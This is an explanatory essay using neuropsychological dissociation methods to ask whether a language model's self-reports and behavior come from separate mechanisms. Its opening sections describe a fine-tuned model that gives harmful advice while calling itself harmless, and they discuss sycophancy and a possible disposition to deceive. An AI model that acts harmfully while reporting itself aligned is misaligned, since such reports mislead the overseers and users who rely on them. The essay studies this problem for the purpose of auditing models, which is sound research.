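# Dissociation as a test of whether a language model's self-model and its behavior policy are separate mechanisms

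## Self-reports, behavior policies and self-models in language models

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen 2.5 32B on bad security advice. For 97% of their test questions, at least one of the copy's ten answers was harmful. When they showed the copy descriptions of a harmless and a harmful AI system and asked which one it resembled, it picked the harmless one every time.

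In neuropsychology, a dissociation occurs when something changes performance on one task but not on another. Neuropsychologists have long used dissociations in patients with brain damage to argue that two abilities rest on separate mechanisms, and they have long disagreed about when that inference is valid. The same reasoning can be applied to language models. If training can change what a model does without changing how it describes itself, its behavior and its self-descriptions may rest on different mechanisms inside the network. Whether that follows depends on how the network works and on what else could produce the same dissociation.

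### What happens inside the network

A language model processes text as a series of short pieces called tokens and computes how likely each possible next token is. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which do their work in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At every token position the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers. These are its activations, the temporary state of the computation. They differ with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, and the running total that passes up through the stack is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding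 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_{\ell-1}$ is the list as it reaches the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has added its part. The attention term mostly brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP term comes from a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, and mostly transforms what is already there or supplies stored facts. For example, at the last position of the text "The capital of France is", attention can bring in information from the earlier words, an MLP can add something that corresponds to Paris, and the end of the stack turns the total into a high probability for "Paris". A readout is a step like this last one, which turns information in the activations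 into a particular kind of output.

The activations at one position are a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. An activation direction is a direction in that space along which some property varies. A common way to find one is to run the model on two sets of texts, such as reckless and cautious ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose, unrealistically, that the list has only two numbers, the current activations are (3, 1), and recklessness lies along (1, 0). The activations then contain 3 units of recklessness. Steering adds more of the direction while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Adding two units here gives (5, 1). Ablation removes a direction or a component, to see which abilities suffer. Ablating the recklessness direction gives (0, 1).

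When applied to directions, both techniques assume that the property varies along a straight line, which Barez and colleagues call a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that although researchers have found a single direction that pushes a model toward or away from refusing requests, this does not show that the model represents refusal nowhere else. The same warning bears on any claim about separate mechanisms.

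Fine-tuning changes a model lastingly, whereas steering leaves its weights unchanged. It trains a finished model further on a small, usually narrow dataset, which makes answers like those in the dataset more likely. Weckauff and colleagues attached small trainable matrices to Qwen's layers and made a single pass through the data. The data covered one kind of bad advice, yet the model also began giving harmful answers to questions about stereotypes and other social topics. Researchers call this spread from narrow training data to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment.

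### Report, policy and self-model

A self-report is what a model says about its own traits, tendencies or likely actions when asked. Examples include choosing between two AI systems, rating how well "I worry about things" applies to it on a five-point scale, and answering yes or no when asked whether a given edit to the prompt would change its answer.

The behavior policy is whatever in the model determines what it does in a task, as opposed to what it says about itself. This distinction needs care because the same network also generates self-reports, token by token. The policy need not be stored as a fact anywhere in the network. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest in *Strangers to Themselves* that a tendency such as how often a model gives in to pushback across many conversations exists only as a procedure in the weights, and that no single run of the network represents it.

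A self-model is a hypothesized internal representation of a language model's own tendencies that serves as the source of its self-reports. The representation would have to carry information about that model in particular, and the model would have to use it when answering questions about itself. It could be out of date, since fine-tuning might change the model's behavior without updating its self-model. The term is stronger than "self-modeling" in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which credits a model with that skill whenever its self-reports match its observed behavior, whether the model introspected, picked up a hint in the question, or relied on general knowledge of how language models behave.

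A language model can often describe its own behavior accurately from general knowledge about AI assistants. For example, an assistant might be asked whether it sometimes drops a correct answer because the user insists on a wrong one. The answer "sometimes, and more on obscure subjects than on simple arithmetic" is quite possibly true, but plenty of published text discusses AI assistants doing this, so a well-read person who had never used that model could give the same answer. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this by asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", and the answers predicted the model's behavior about as well as its answers about itself did.

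Fine-tuned models allow a subtler version of the same guess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that, after training on insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure". This may be self-knowledge, but training on harmful examples might instead push a model into playing a malicious assistant. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing that part would describe itself as misaligned without any access to its own internal state.

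Wrong self-reports are also hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a grade-school arithmetic problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When the researchers asked each model whether the edit would change its answer, both answered no. A model would make this mistake if it had no self-model, or if its self-model were too coarse to cover the case.

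### Four explanations of a gap

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) names three explanations that comparisons of inputs and outputs cannot tell apart, and the work on generic self-descriptions adds a fourth. The four make different predictions about what happens when something changes either the report or the behavior.

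#### Separate representations

On the most literal reading, the model's harmful answers and its self-description depend on different information in the activations, and fine-tuning on security advice changed only the information behind the answers. A change confined to one representation should then affect only the corresponding output. Steering along one direction should make the model call itself reckless while it still chooses safe options, and steering along another should make it choose risky options while it still calls itself careful. If a dataset shifts both self-report and behavior, then on this reading training happened to change both representations.

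#### One representation, separate readouts

Alternatively, the model may have a single representation of, say, how harmful the assistant is, which two readouts turn into a self-rating in one context and an action in another. Self-ratings and actions could then disagree without a second representation. For example, if harmful answers begin once the shared quantity passes 0.3, and harmful self-descriptions only once it passes 0.8, fine-tuning that raises the quantity to 0.5 would produce a model that acts harmfully and calls itself aligned.

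If a model's self-reports and behavior are read out from a shared representation, a large enough change to that representation should change both, while a change to one readout should change only that readout's output. So a self-report that stays the same while behavior shifts does not refute this account. It would be evidence against the account if researchers searched the activations thoroughly and found nothing that changed both.

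#### An artefact of the asking

A questionnaire and a task differ in wording, format and context, so they may put the model in different states. If so, a gap between the model's answers and its behavior would reveal little about the model's representations.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how badly a questionnaire can go wrong. They gave 56 models a personality inventory in which some items point toward a trait ("I worry about things") and others point away from it ("I keep my cool"). They write a respondent's answer to an item as

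$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the respondent's trait, $k$ is +1 or −1 depending on which way the item points, $b$ is a bias toward one end of the scale whatever the item asks, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, and a bias pushes them in the same direction. Across respondents, therefore, the covariance between the average answers to the two kinds equals the variance of $b$ minus the variance of $\theta$. For neuroticism the correlation was −0.82 among about 21,000 people and +0.68 among the models. Over all five traits in the inventory, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. Anyone who compared such scores with behavior would probably find a gap, and it would be no evidence of two mechanisms, because differences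 in the scores hardly reflect what the items ask.

A fixed bias toward "A" or "B" cannot explain the security-advice model's choices. Weckauff and colleagues varied which description came first, so a model with that bias would have chosen the harmless system only about half the time.

The answer options can also change how closely the same model's stated values match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice between two options. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also offered "equal preference" and "depends". Offering these options in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation for many models to around zero or below.

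Agreement between self-reports and behavior can also be an artefact of measuring both in the same conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then tested their behavior. For sycophancy, here the tendency to go along with others, intention and behavior correlated at +0.47 within one conversation and at −0.07 across separate ones. Behavior changed between the two set-ups while self-reports stayed fairly stable, which suggests that having the questionnaire in the conversation influenced what the model did next. For honesty, the correlation fell only from +0.67 to +0.53, so sharing a conversation does not explain all of the agreement.

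If the gap between self-reports and behavior is an artefact of how the questions are asked, then questions that match the task more closely should shrink it without any change to the model. In that case, if researchers make the same change inside the model for both the questionnaire and the task, both outputs should shift.

#### No self-model, only a general picture of AI assistants

Finally, language models may have no self-model that could dissociate from their behavior. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants, and a tendency to give more flattering answers when the question says "you". If so, fine-tuning that changes a model's behavior should not change its self-reports, unless the data also changes what kind of assistant seems to be speaking. Training that changes the theory should change the self-reports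 even if behavior stays the same. A model's self-reports should also describe other models about as accurately as they describe the model itself.

A model's self-report might stay the same while its behavior changes because the report comes from a self-model separate from the behavior policy, or because it comes from a general picture of AI assistants. These accounts are easy to confuse because that general picture is itself a representation, and presumably a different one from whatever produces harmful advice. An experiment could therefore show that report and behavior depend on separate mechanisms without showing that either mechanism is a self-model.

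The evidence against self-models is contested. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning they have information about themselves that an observer with the same behavioral record would lack. Barez and colleagues review experiments on both sides and judge that such access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

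### Judging a model by asking it

Asking a model how it behaves is easier than running it through many tasks and grading what it does, especially for agents that act over many steps. *AgentHabit* (2026) tested how accurate the answers are, using 14 models and 23 kinds of choice that arise in everyday tasks, such as how to respond when the constraints in a request cannot all be met. The behavior that a model named as typical of itself was its most common one 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random picking.

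Using a model's self-reports to predict its behavior assumes that one disposition underlies both what it says and what it does. Developers rely on the same assumption when they write an instruction like "be risk-averse" and expect it to carry over into every task. How much of this practice is worth keeping depends on why reports and behavior differ. If the problem is how the questions are asked, better questionnaires would help. If reports and behavior share a representation but the model reports it inaccurately, an auditor with access to the activations could measure that representation directly. If the representations are separate, training aimed at the self-description could teach a model to give the desired answers without changing its behavior.

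## Single and double dissociation as evidence for separate modules

The copy of Qwen that learned to give harmful answers but still described itself as harmless shows a single dissociation, because it involves only one intervention. A double dissociation requires two interventions, one that affects task I but not task II, and another that affects task II but not task I. Neuropsychologists regard a double dissociation as much better evidence than a single dissociation that two tasks depend on separate modules. A module here is a component that contributes to some tasks but not others, and that an injury can damage separately.

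*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the principle back to at least 1825, but the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear working definition in 1955.

### Why Teuber wanted a second patient

Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage left the sense of touch intact, the temporal lobes might serve vision in particular. But as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation*, Teuber saw that both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with vision more vulnerable to damage. He called this possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

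He had a precedent in Karl Lashley's work on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any area, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while destroying up to 50% had no effect on its habit of running a simpler one. So a rat missing 30% of its cortex would fail in the complex maze and succeed in the simple one, even though on Lashley's account no part of the cortex was special to either.

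Teuber's remedy was to look for a patient with the reverse pattern and damage somewhere else. Say patient A does normally on touch (task I) and badly on vision (task II), while patient B does badly on touch and normally on vision. In Davies's reconstruction, the scores support separate localization in three steps:

1. A's failure on vision suggests that vision depends on tissue at the site of A's injury.
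2. B's normal vision suggests that vision does not depend on tissue at the site of B's injury.
3. B's failure on touch suggests that touch is not simply the hardier ability. If it were, an injury that spared vision should have spared touch too.

The same reasoning with the patients swapped shows that touch depends on something at B's site and not at A's. The argument combines scores from two people, so it assumes that they had the same arrangement of modules before their injuries, and that the injuries removed parts without adding new ones.

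Teuber thought conclusive proof required a double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, replied in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, though he later called the argument pragmatic and "no less valuable for that".

The security-advice model shows only a single dissociation: its behavior changed, but its self-description did not. Fine-tuning may disturb behavior more easily than self-description. This would happen if both depended on one shared quantity and harmful answers appeared at a lower level of it than changes in self-description. To rule this out, researchers would want a second kind of training that changes the self-description but not the behavior.

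If training on one dataset changed both the self-model and the behavior policy, that would not establish that they are a single mechanism. Neuropsychologists distrust associations between impairments because two separate modules can be so close together in the brain that almost any injury to one also damages the other.

### HM and KF

The best-known double dissociation comes from two patients with memory problems. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that new information first enters a short-term store, which holds a few items for a few seconds, and passes from there into long-term memory. The usual measure of the short-term store is digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat immediately after hearing it.

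In 1953, when HM was 27, a surgeon removed parts of the inner temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Milner, Corkin and Teuber followed him for 14 years and reported the results in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (1968). His IQ was 104 before the operation and 118 in 1962. He could repeat six digits forward and five backward immediately after hearing them, but he could hardly retain anything new for longer than that. While in hospital for tests, he rang for the night nurse on three nights to ask where he was and how he had got there. Healthy people of similar age and intelligence learned a maze with 28 choice points in fewer than 25 trials, while HM made no progress in 215. He learned a version short enough to fit within his immediate memory span, but it took him 155 trials.

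The standard theory could explain why surgery damaged HM's long-term memory but not his short-term memory. If long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus some further mechanism, the surgeon had removed that further mechanism. The theory ruled out the reverse pattern. When Elizabeth Warrington told Tim Shallice that she had a patient with damaged short-term memory and intact long-term memory, he answered, by his own later account, that this was "theoretically impossible".

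*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes KF, a 28-year-old man who had fractured the left rear of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. When Warrington and Shallice read him digits at one per second, he repeated single digits perfectly but got only 12 of 20 pairs and 1 of 20 strings of four right. Yet he learned normally. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, where healthy people in their twenties averaged 15.72 with a standard deviation of 2.81. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven trials, against an average of nine for healthy people, and still recalled seven of the words two months later.

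Repeating digits also takes hearing and speech, so Warrington and Shallice checked whether either explained KF's difficulty. They read him lists of digits and letters and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He tapped for 39 of 40 targets, so his hearing was quick enough. He did no better when he could answer by pointing to printed digits instead of speaking. He got none of 20 three-digit strings right by pointing and six of 20 by speaking. He did better with digits he saw, repeating 19 of 20 printed pairs compared with 12 of 20 spoken ones. He had therefore lost short-term memory for speech in particular, and they suggested that visual material has a separate short-term store.

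KF's case turned opinion toward models in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store that digit span measures. It does not quite refute the old view, because KF's short-term store was reduced but not gone. All information could still pass through that store if learning a word list needs only a small part of its capacity. Both patients' scores would fit this account if HM had lost the further component and KF had lost most of a store that learning barely uses. But if the store can lose most of its capacity without any effect on learning, it is unlikely to be what limits learning.

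A similar upset happened in research on reading. Theories in the 1960s held that a reader must turn print into sound before reaching the meaning of a word. Then a patient known as GR, who had a missile wound to the left side of his brain, read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Guilty" and "hangman" are close in meaning but share no sounds, so GR was evidently getting from print to meaning without first turning the print into sound.

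The cases of KF and GR each counted as evidence against a theory on their own, because each theory allowed one ability to be impaired without the other but not the reverse. Likewise, if a theory holds that a language model derives its self-reports from whatever drives its behavior, then a change in the model's behavior without a change in its self-reports is evidence against that theory, although a defender could still say that the change was too small to show up in them.

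Later research has complicated the evidence from HM. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*, a study of five patients with amnesia, concludes that accurate short-term memory for relations depends on an intact hippocampus, one of the structures in the region that HM's surgeon operated on. Digit span survives damage there, but it is only one task, and a dissociation between two tasks does not necessarily extend to all the tasks that psychologists classify as short-term or long-term memory.

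### What the sites of the injuries added

HM and KF had injuries in different places, as Teuber's definition required, and so did another set of patients whom Milner and colleagues compared. In a card-sorting test, KM, who had lost the front of both frontal lobes, kept applying rules that had stopped working. But he made only one mistake when he had to pick out, from an array of 25 faces, the 12 he had seen 90 seconds earlier. HM and two other patients with hippocampal damage readily dropped outdated rules but recognized faces badly.

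From the 1960s on, cognitive neuropsychologists used brain damage to study how the mind works and cared less about where in the brain it happens, so they dropped the requirement about sites. Their definition of double dissociation requires only that one patient does normally on task I and badly on task II while another shows the opposite. This definition suits a science of the mind, but it leaves out evidence, and Davies uses a made-up case to work out how much is lost.

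He imagines a brain with only two locations and compares the theory that a single system performs both tasks with the theory that each task has its own system. He assumes that if there is a single system, two patients will show a double dissociation with a probability of 0.001. If there are two systems, he assumes an even chance that both are spread across the whole brain, in which case the probability is again 0.001, and an even chance that each has its own location. If each has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the two patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place.

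Suppose we know nothing about the sites and consider "same" and "different" equally likely. The probability of a double dissociation on the two-system theory is then the average of the four cases:

$$\frac{0.001 + 0.001 + 0.1 + 0}{4} = 0.0255$$

That is 25.5 times the probability on the one-system theory. Once we learn that the injuries are in different places, only two cases remain:

$$\frac{0.001 + 0.1}{2} = 0.0505$$

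The ratio rises to 50.5, so knowing the sites roughly doubles the weight of the evidence. Davies chose these figures only for illustration. He also shows that the gain depends on the two brains having the same layout. If the system at the left location in one patient were just as likely to be at the right location in the other, knowing the sites would add nothing.

### Resource artefacts

Teuber's worry about fragile tasks applies to single dissociations. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice showed that it also applies to some double dissociations, although neuropsychologists had long assumed that a double dissociation ruled it out.

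Some patients can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a damaged reading system fails on them first, and there is no need to propose a separate module for them. Shallice called this a resource artefact, a dissociation that one system produces because two tasks differ in how much of it they need. "Resource" means how much of the system still works. The only assumption about resource is that having less of it never improves performance on a task.

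Now take two patients with damage to the same system, mild in A and severe in B, and suppose they score as follows.

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (mild damage) | 90 | 60 |
| Patient B (severe damage) | 20 | 35 |

Different amounts of damage to a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation. A does much better on task I than on task II, and B does better on task II than on task I, but B is worse than A on both tasks, as one would expect if B had more damage to the same system. As damage increases, performance on task I holds up well at first and then collapses, while performance on task II drops early and then declines more slowly.

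Curves like these are plausible. Bates and colleagues give an example of two patients who have 75% and 30% of some capacity left, such as attention or working memory. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On the other, it follows an S-shaped curve, common in research on attention, and hardly changes until about 30% of the capacity is gone. The first patient does better on the S-shaped task than on the proportional one, and the second patient shows the opposite pattern, although they differ only in how much capacity they have lost.

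If B's score on task II in the table were 80 instead of 35, B would beat A on that task, and a single resource could no longer explain the scores. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the amounts of the resource that the patients have left. A's higher score on task I, 90 against 20, implies that $r_A > r_B$, because having less of the resource never improves a score. But B's higher score on task II, 80 against 60, would imply that $r_B > r_A$, which contradicts the first inequality.

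So there are two patterns here, and people easily run them together:

- **Opposite best tasks:** each patient does better on a different task. One resource can produce this.
- **Opposite best patients:** each task is done better by a different patient. One resource cannot produce this, as long as losing some of it never improves performance.

The original table has only the first pattern, and the changed table has both. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls a double dissociation weak if it has only the first pattern.

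HM and KF had opposite impairments. HM had a digit span of six but was severely deficient at learning and recalling words, while KF had a digit span of two but learned word lists as fast as healthy people did. The two men did not take identical learning tests, but the gap in their learning is so wide that this hardly matters.

For language models, the test should compare two fine-tuned copies of the same model on each measure. One copy should show the larger shift in behavior, and the other the larger shift in self-reports. It would not be enough for one copy's behavior to shift more than its own self-reports while the other copy showed the reverse. Comparing the copies on each measure also avoids having to decide whether 20 points on a questionnaire is more or less than 20 points on a task.

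### How big a difference has to be

Test scores are noisy, and noise can look like a dissociation. A common rule counted a patient as dissociated if one score fell below the normal range and the other fell within it. If the normal range starts at 85 on both tasks, a patient who scores 84 on one and 86 on the other counts as dissociated, even though the two-point difference might disappear the next day.

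Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, therefore added the requirement that the patient's two scores differ significantly from each other. They also objected that the usual test for a deficit treats the average and spread of a control group as if they were exactly known. Control groups in single-case studies are typically small, so the test has to allow for uncertainty in both.

The conventional criteria do badly without the extra requirement. In the simulations in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* (2005), they very often classified patients with equally large deficits on both tasks as dissociated, which no test should do.

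Whether a difference is big also depends on how strongly the two tasks correlate in the population. Suppose someone's standardized score is 1 point higher on task I than on task II. If the tasks are uncorrelated, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so a gap of 1 is unremarkable. If they correlate at 0.9, the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.45$, and the same gap is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Bates and colleagues compared methods on two large groups of patients and found that ignoring the correlation can miss many dissociated cases, especially when the correlation is strong.

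A significant difference between each patient's two scores does not guarantee that each patient is really better than the other on one task. With the cut-off still at 85, suppose A scores 98 on task I and 83 on task II, while B scores 40 and 86. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, and the gaps within each patient, 15 and 46 points, may both be significant. Shallice (1991), in his *Précis* of the 1988 book, recommends such dissociations, which he calls classical, because they minimize artefacts. But on task II the patients differ by only three points. If that difference is noise, damage to a single resource can explain all four scores, because performance on task II could level off at around 85 after mild damage while performance on task I keeps falling. Davies concludes that it matters less whether the better scores are normal than whether each patient clearly beats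 the other on one task.

### What opposite best patients leave open

If the scores pass all these tests, the boldest explanation is that two completely separate systems perform the two tasks. Shallice never claimed that this was the only possible explanation, and complained that researchers had begun to treat such explanations "as almost having the force of a logical inference". Researchers have since found more alternatives by simulating networks, but three others require no simulation.

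A double dissociation can occur even if the two systems overlap. Each task could use some modules of its own and share others, and damage to the unshared modules would produce the dissociation. This is a serious possibility for self-reports and behavior, because both could depend on a single representation with a separate readout for each. Two rounds of training that each altered a different readout would then produce a double dissociation. Even a flawless double dissociation would therefore show at most that the two paths differ somewhere.

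It is also possible that no module serves only one task. Suppose task I gets 80% of its score from module M1 and 20% from module M2, and task II gets 20% from M1 and 80% from M2. Halving the capacity of M1 lowers task I from 100 to 60 and task II only to 90. Halving M2 instead lowers task I to 90 and task II to 60. The patients are opposite in the strong sense, even though both modules contribute to both tasks. More severe damage could reveal this, because losing M1 entirely would lower task II to 80, whereas losing a module that served only task I would not affect task II. Mild interventions are therefore the least informative about whether a spared task depends on the damaged part.

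Shallice's most radical example is a perfect double dissociation without separate modules. One patient has a blind spot 15 degrees from the center of vision and sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse. The cells for both positions lie in one continuous map of the visual field, and the two injuries damaged different parts of it. A language model's activations also form a continuous space, and two rounds of fine-tuning could disturb different regions of it, one that matters more for self-reports and one that matters more for behavior, even if no boundary separates them.

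## Reversed association, the pattern that rules out a single process

If two patients each beat the other on one task, they must differ in more than a single resource, unless losing some of that resource can improve a score. Such an improvement is unlikely after a brain injury, but changes in other quantities can raise one score and lower another. On a timed test, for example, a cautious person makes fewer mistakes than a hasty one but also answers fewer questions, even if they differ only in caution. Likewise, a single disposition to deceive could make a language model behave worse and describe itself more favorably.

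In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) proposed a pattern called reversed association, which excludes this case as well. They defined it as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. A relation is monotonic if it never changes direction, though it may have flat stretches. They wanted psychologists to look for reversed associations instead of dissociations, because a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They also thought that arguments from dissociation depend on interventions having selective effects, an assumption that most psychologists would reject.

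### From interventions to scores

Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, describe Dunn and Kirsner's framework in two steps. An intervention $v$, such as an injury, an hour of practice or a round of fine-tuning, sets the level of one or more processes, $p = f(v)$. The processes then determine the scores on two tasks, $t_1 = g_1(p)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p)$. Researchers choose $v$ and observe $t_1$ and $t_2$, but they cannot see $p$ and usually do not know $f$, $g_1$ or $g_2$.

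Models of the two tasks differ in how many processes they contain and which tasks use them:

- In a single-process model, both scores depend on the same $p$.
- In a process-pure model, each task has a process to itself, so $t_1 = g_1(p_1)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p_2)$.
- In a shared-process model, at least one task uses both processes, for example $t_1 = g_1(p_1, p_2)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p_2)$.

Two processes are functionally dependent if the level of one determines the level of the other, $p_2 = h(p_1)$. Temperature and pressure are different properties of a gas, but in a sealed, rigid tank they are functionally dependent because heating the gas always raises its pressure.

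### Why one process cannot produce the pattern

A reversed association requires two comparisons between conditions. In the first, one condition scores higher on both tasks, which is a positive association. In the second, one condition has a higher $t_1$ but a lower $t_2$ than the other, which is a negative association. The two comparisons can share a condition, so three conditions are enough.

Now suppose that a single process $p$ determines both scores and that $g_1$ and $g_2$ are monotonic.

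1. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ both rise with $p$, or both fall, no change in $p$ can raise one score and lower the other. A negative association is impossible.
2. If one function rises and the other falls, no change in $p$ can raise both scores. A positive association is impossible.

A reversed association contains both a positive and a negative association between the two measures, so a single process cannot produce it. The proof does not depend on how the interventions set $p$ or on the shapes of $g_1$ and $g_2$, which may be curved or have jumps. So a shared measure of harmfulness with thresholds at 0.3 for answers and 0.8 for self-descriptions can produce a single dissociation but never a reversed association.

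Patient A scores 90 on the first task and 60 on the second, while patient B scores 20 and 80. These scores show only a negative association, which one process could produce if it helped with one task and hindered the other. If an uninjured person scores 95 on both tasks, the reversed association is complete. That person beats A on both tasks, so the process cannot help with one and hinder the other.

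Neuropsychologists usually know already that both functions rise with $p$. Researchers who know this do not need the third person, because a negative association is then enough to rule out a single process. Without that knowledge, a negative association alone is weak evidence against a single process. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) gives the example of two measures that cross as an experimental factor changes. A single process explains the crossing if one measure rises with that process and the other falls.

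### Two processes that move together

Dunn and Kirsner thought that a reversed association showed more than the presence of a second process. They wrote that it could appear only when the processes were functionally independent. Kadlec and van Rooij refuted this with a counterexample. With the simplest possible second task, it is

$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2, \qquad t_2 = p_1, \qquad p_2 = -p_1^2$$

where $p_1$ is never negative. All three functions are monotonic: $t_1$ rises with either process, $t_2$ rises with $p_1$, and $p_2$ falls as $p_1$ rises.

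| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The scores $t_1$ and $t_2$ both rise as $p_1$ increases from 0.2 to 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, $t_1$ falls while $t_2$ keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though $p_1$ determines everything else.

An athlete's training might build fitness ($p_1$) but also cause fatigue ($p_2$, negative because it lowers performance), with fatigue growing faster than fitness. A race tomorrow depends on both, whereas a race after two weeks of rest depends on fitness alone. As the athlete trains harder, tomorrow's result improves and then gets worse, while the rested result keeps improving.

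Kadlec and van Rooij worked out which models can produce a reversed association under different assumptions. Throughout the table, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are monotonic.

| Model | $h$ can be any function | $h$ is monotonic | $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h$ all rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Two dependent processes, one for each task | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
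| Two dependent processes, at least one shared | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Two independent processes | possible | possible | possible |

They state the condition in the last column more broadly, for functions that all increase or all decrease, but it fails when all three decrease. Changing the sign of both scores in their example makes $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h$ all decrease, and the reversed association remains.

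A single process could also produce the scores in this example. Substituting for $p_2$ gives $t_1 = p_1 - p_1^2$, so $t_1$ would have to rise with $p_1$ until $p_1 = 0.5$ and then fall. Dunn and Kirsner treated two dependent processes as indistinguishable from one. Kadlec and van Rooij reply that two different processes are still two, even if one determines the other. Both descriptions fit the scores exactly, so the scores alone are not enough to choose between them.

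A similar ambiguity arises with human self-knowledge. In *The functional independence of trait and behavioral self-knowledge*, Klein, Babey and Sherman (1997) used reversed association in one experiment to argue that judging one's own traits and remembering one's own behavior rely on independent memory systems. In another experiment, 19 students judged whether traits described them and recalled occasions when they had shown those traits. On average, they took 1,973 milliseconds to judge the traits that described them best, 2,589 for those in the middle and 2,305 for those that described them least. Their recall times rose steadily from the most to the least descriptive traits.

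From the best-fitting traits to the middle group, recall and judgment times both rise. From the middle group to the worst-fitting traits, recall slows further while judgment speeds up. The averages therefore form a reversed association, although the drop in judgment time was not statistically reliable. Even if it were, a single quantity, how well the trait fits, could explain the pattern. People may find it easy to say yes to a trait that clearly fits and no to one that clearly does not, and hesitate over those in between. Judgment time would then not be a monotonic function of fit, and the proof would not apply.

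### State-trace analysis

Donald Bamber introduced state-trace analysis, a graphical method for this kind of problem, in 1979. Researchers plot one measure against the other, with a point for each condition. If a single quantity varies across the conditions, each of its values corresponds to one point, so the points lie on a curve. If two or more vary, the points can spread over an area. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, describe the aim as measuring the width of a bottleneck between what the experimenters change and what they record.

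A curve that can bend freely can pass through any handful of points, so Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, assume that each measure is a monotonic function of the quantity behind it. The curve must then always rise or always fall, and a single reversed association is enough to reject it. They consider the assumption modest. If memory could get stronger while scores on a memory test went down, psychologists could not infer anything about memory from a change in the scores.

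Ashby and Bamber reply that well-known models violate the assumption. In some tasks people do best when they divide their attention equally between two features of an object, so paying more attention to one feature helps up to a point and then hurts. They recommend Bamber's original approach, which allows the curve to change direction. In the athlete's case, Bamber's test would show, with enough points, a single curve that doubles back, and so one varying quantity, while the monotonic test would reject one quantity after three points.

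Newell and Dunn claimed in a 2008 paper, quoted by Ashby and Bamber, that state-trace analysis "overcomes all of the flaws of dissociation logic". An example from category learning shows why they preferred it. In 2006, Zeithamova and Maddox found that keeping something else in mind impaired people's ability to learn rule-based categories but had little effect on their ability to learn others. They inferred that people have two learning systems. Newell, Dunn and Kalish applied state-trace analysis to this dissociation and found that the results were consistent with one monotonic curve, provided that they excluded participants who had learned nothing.

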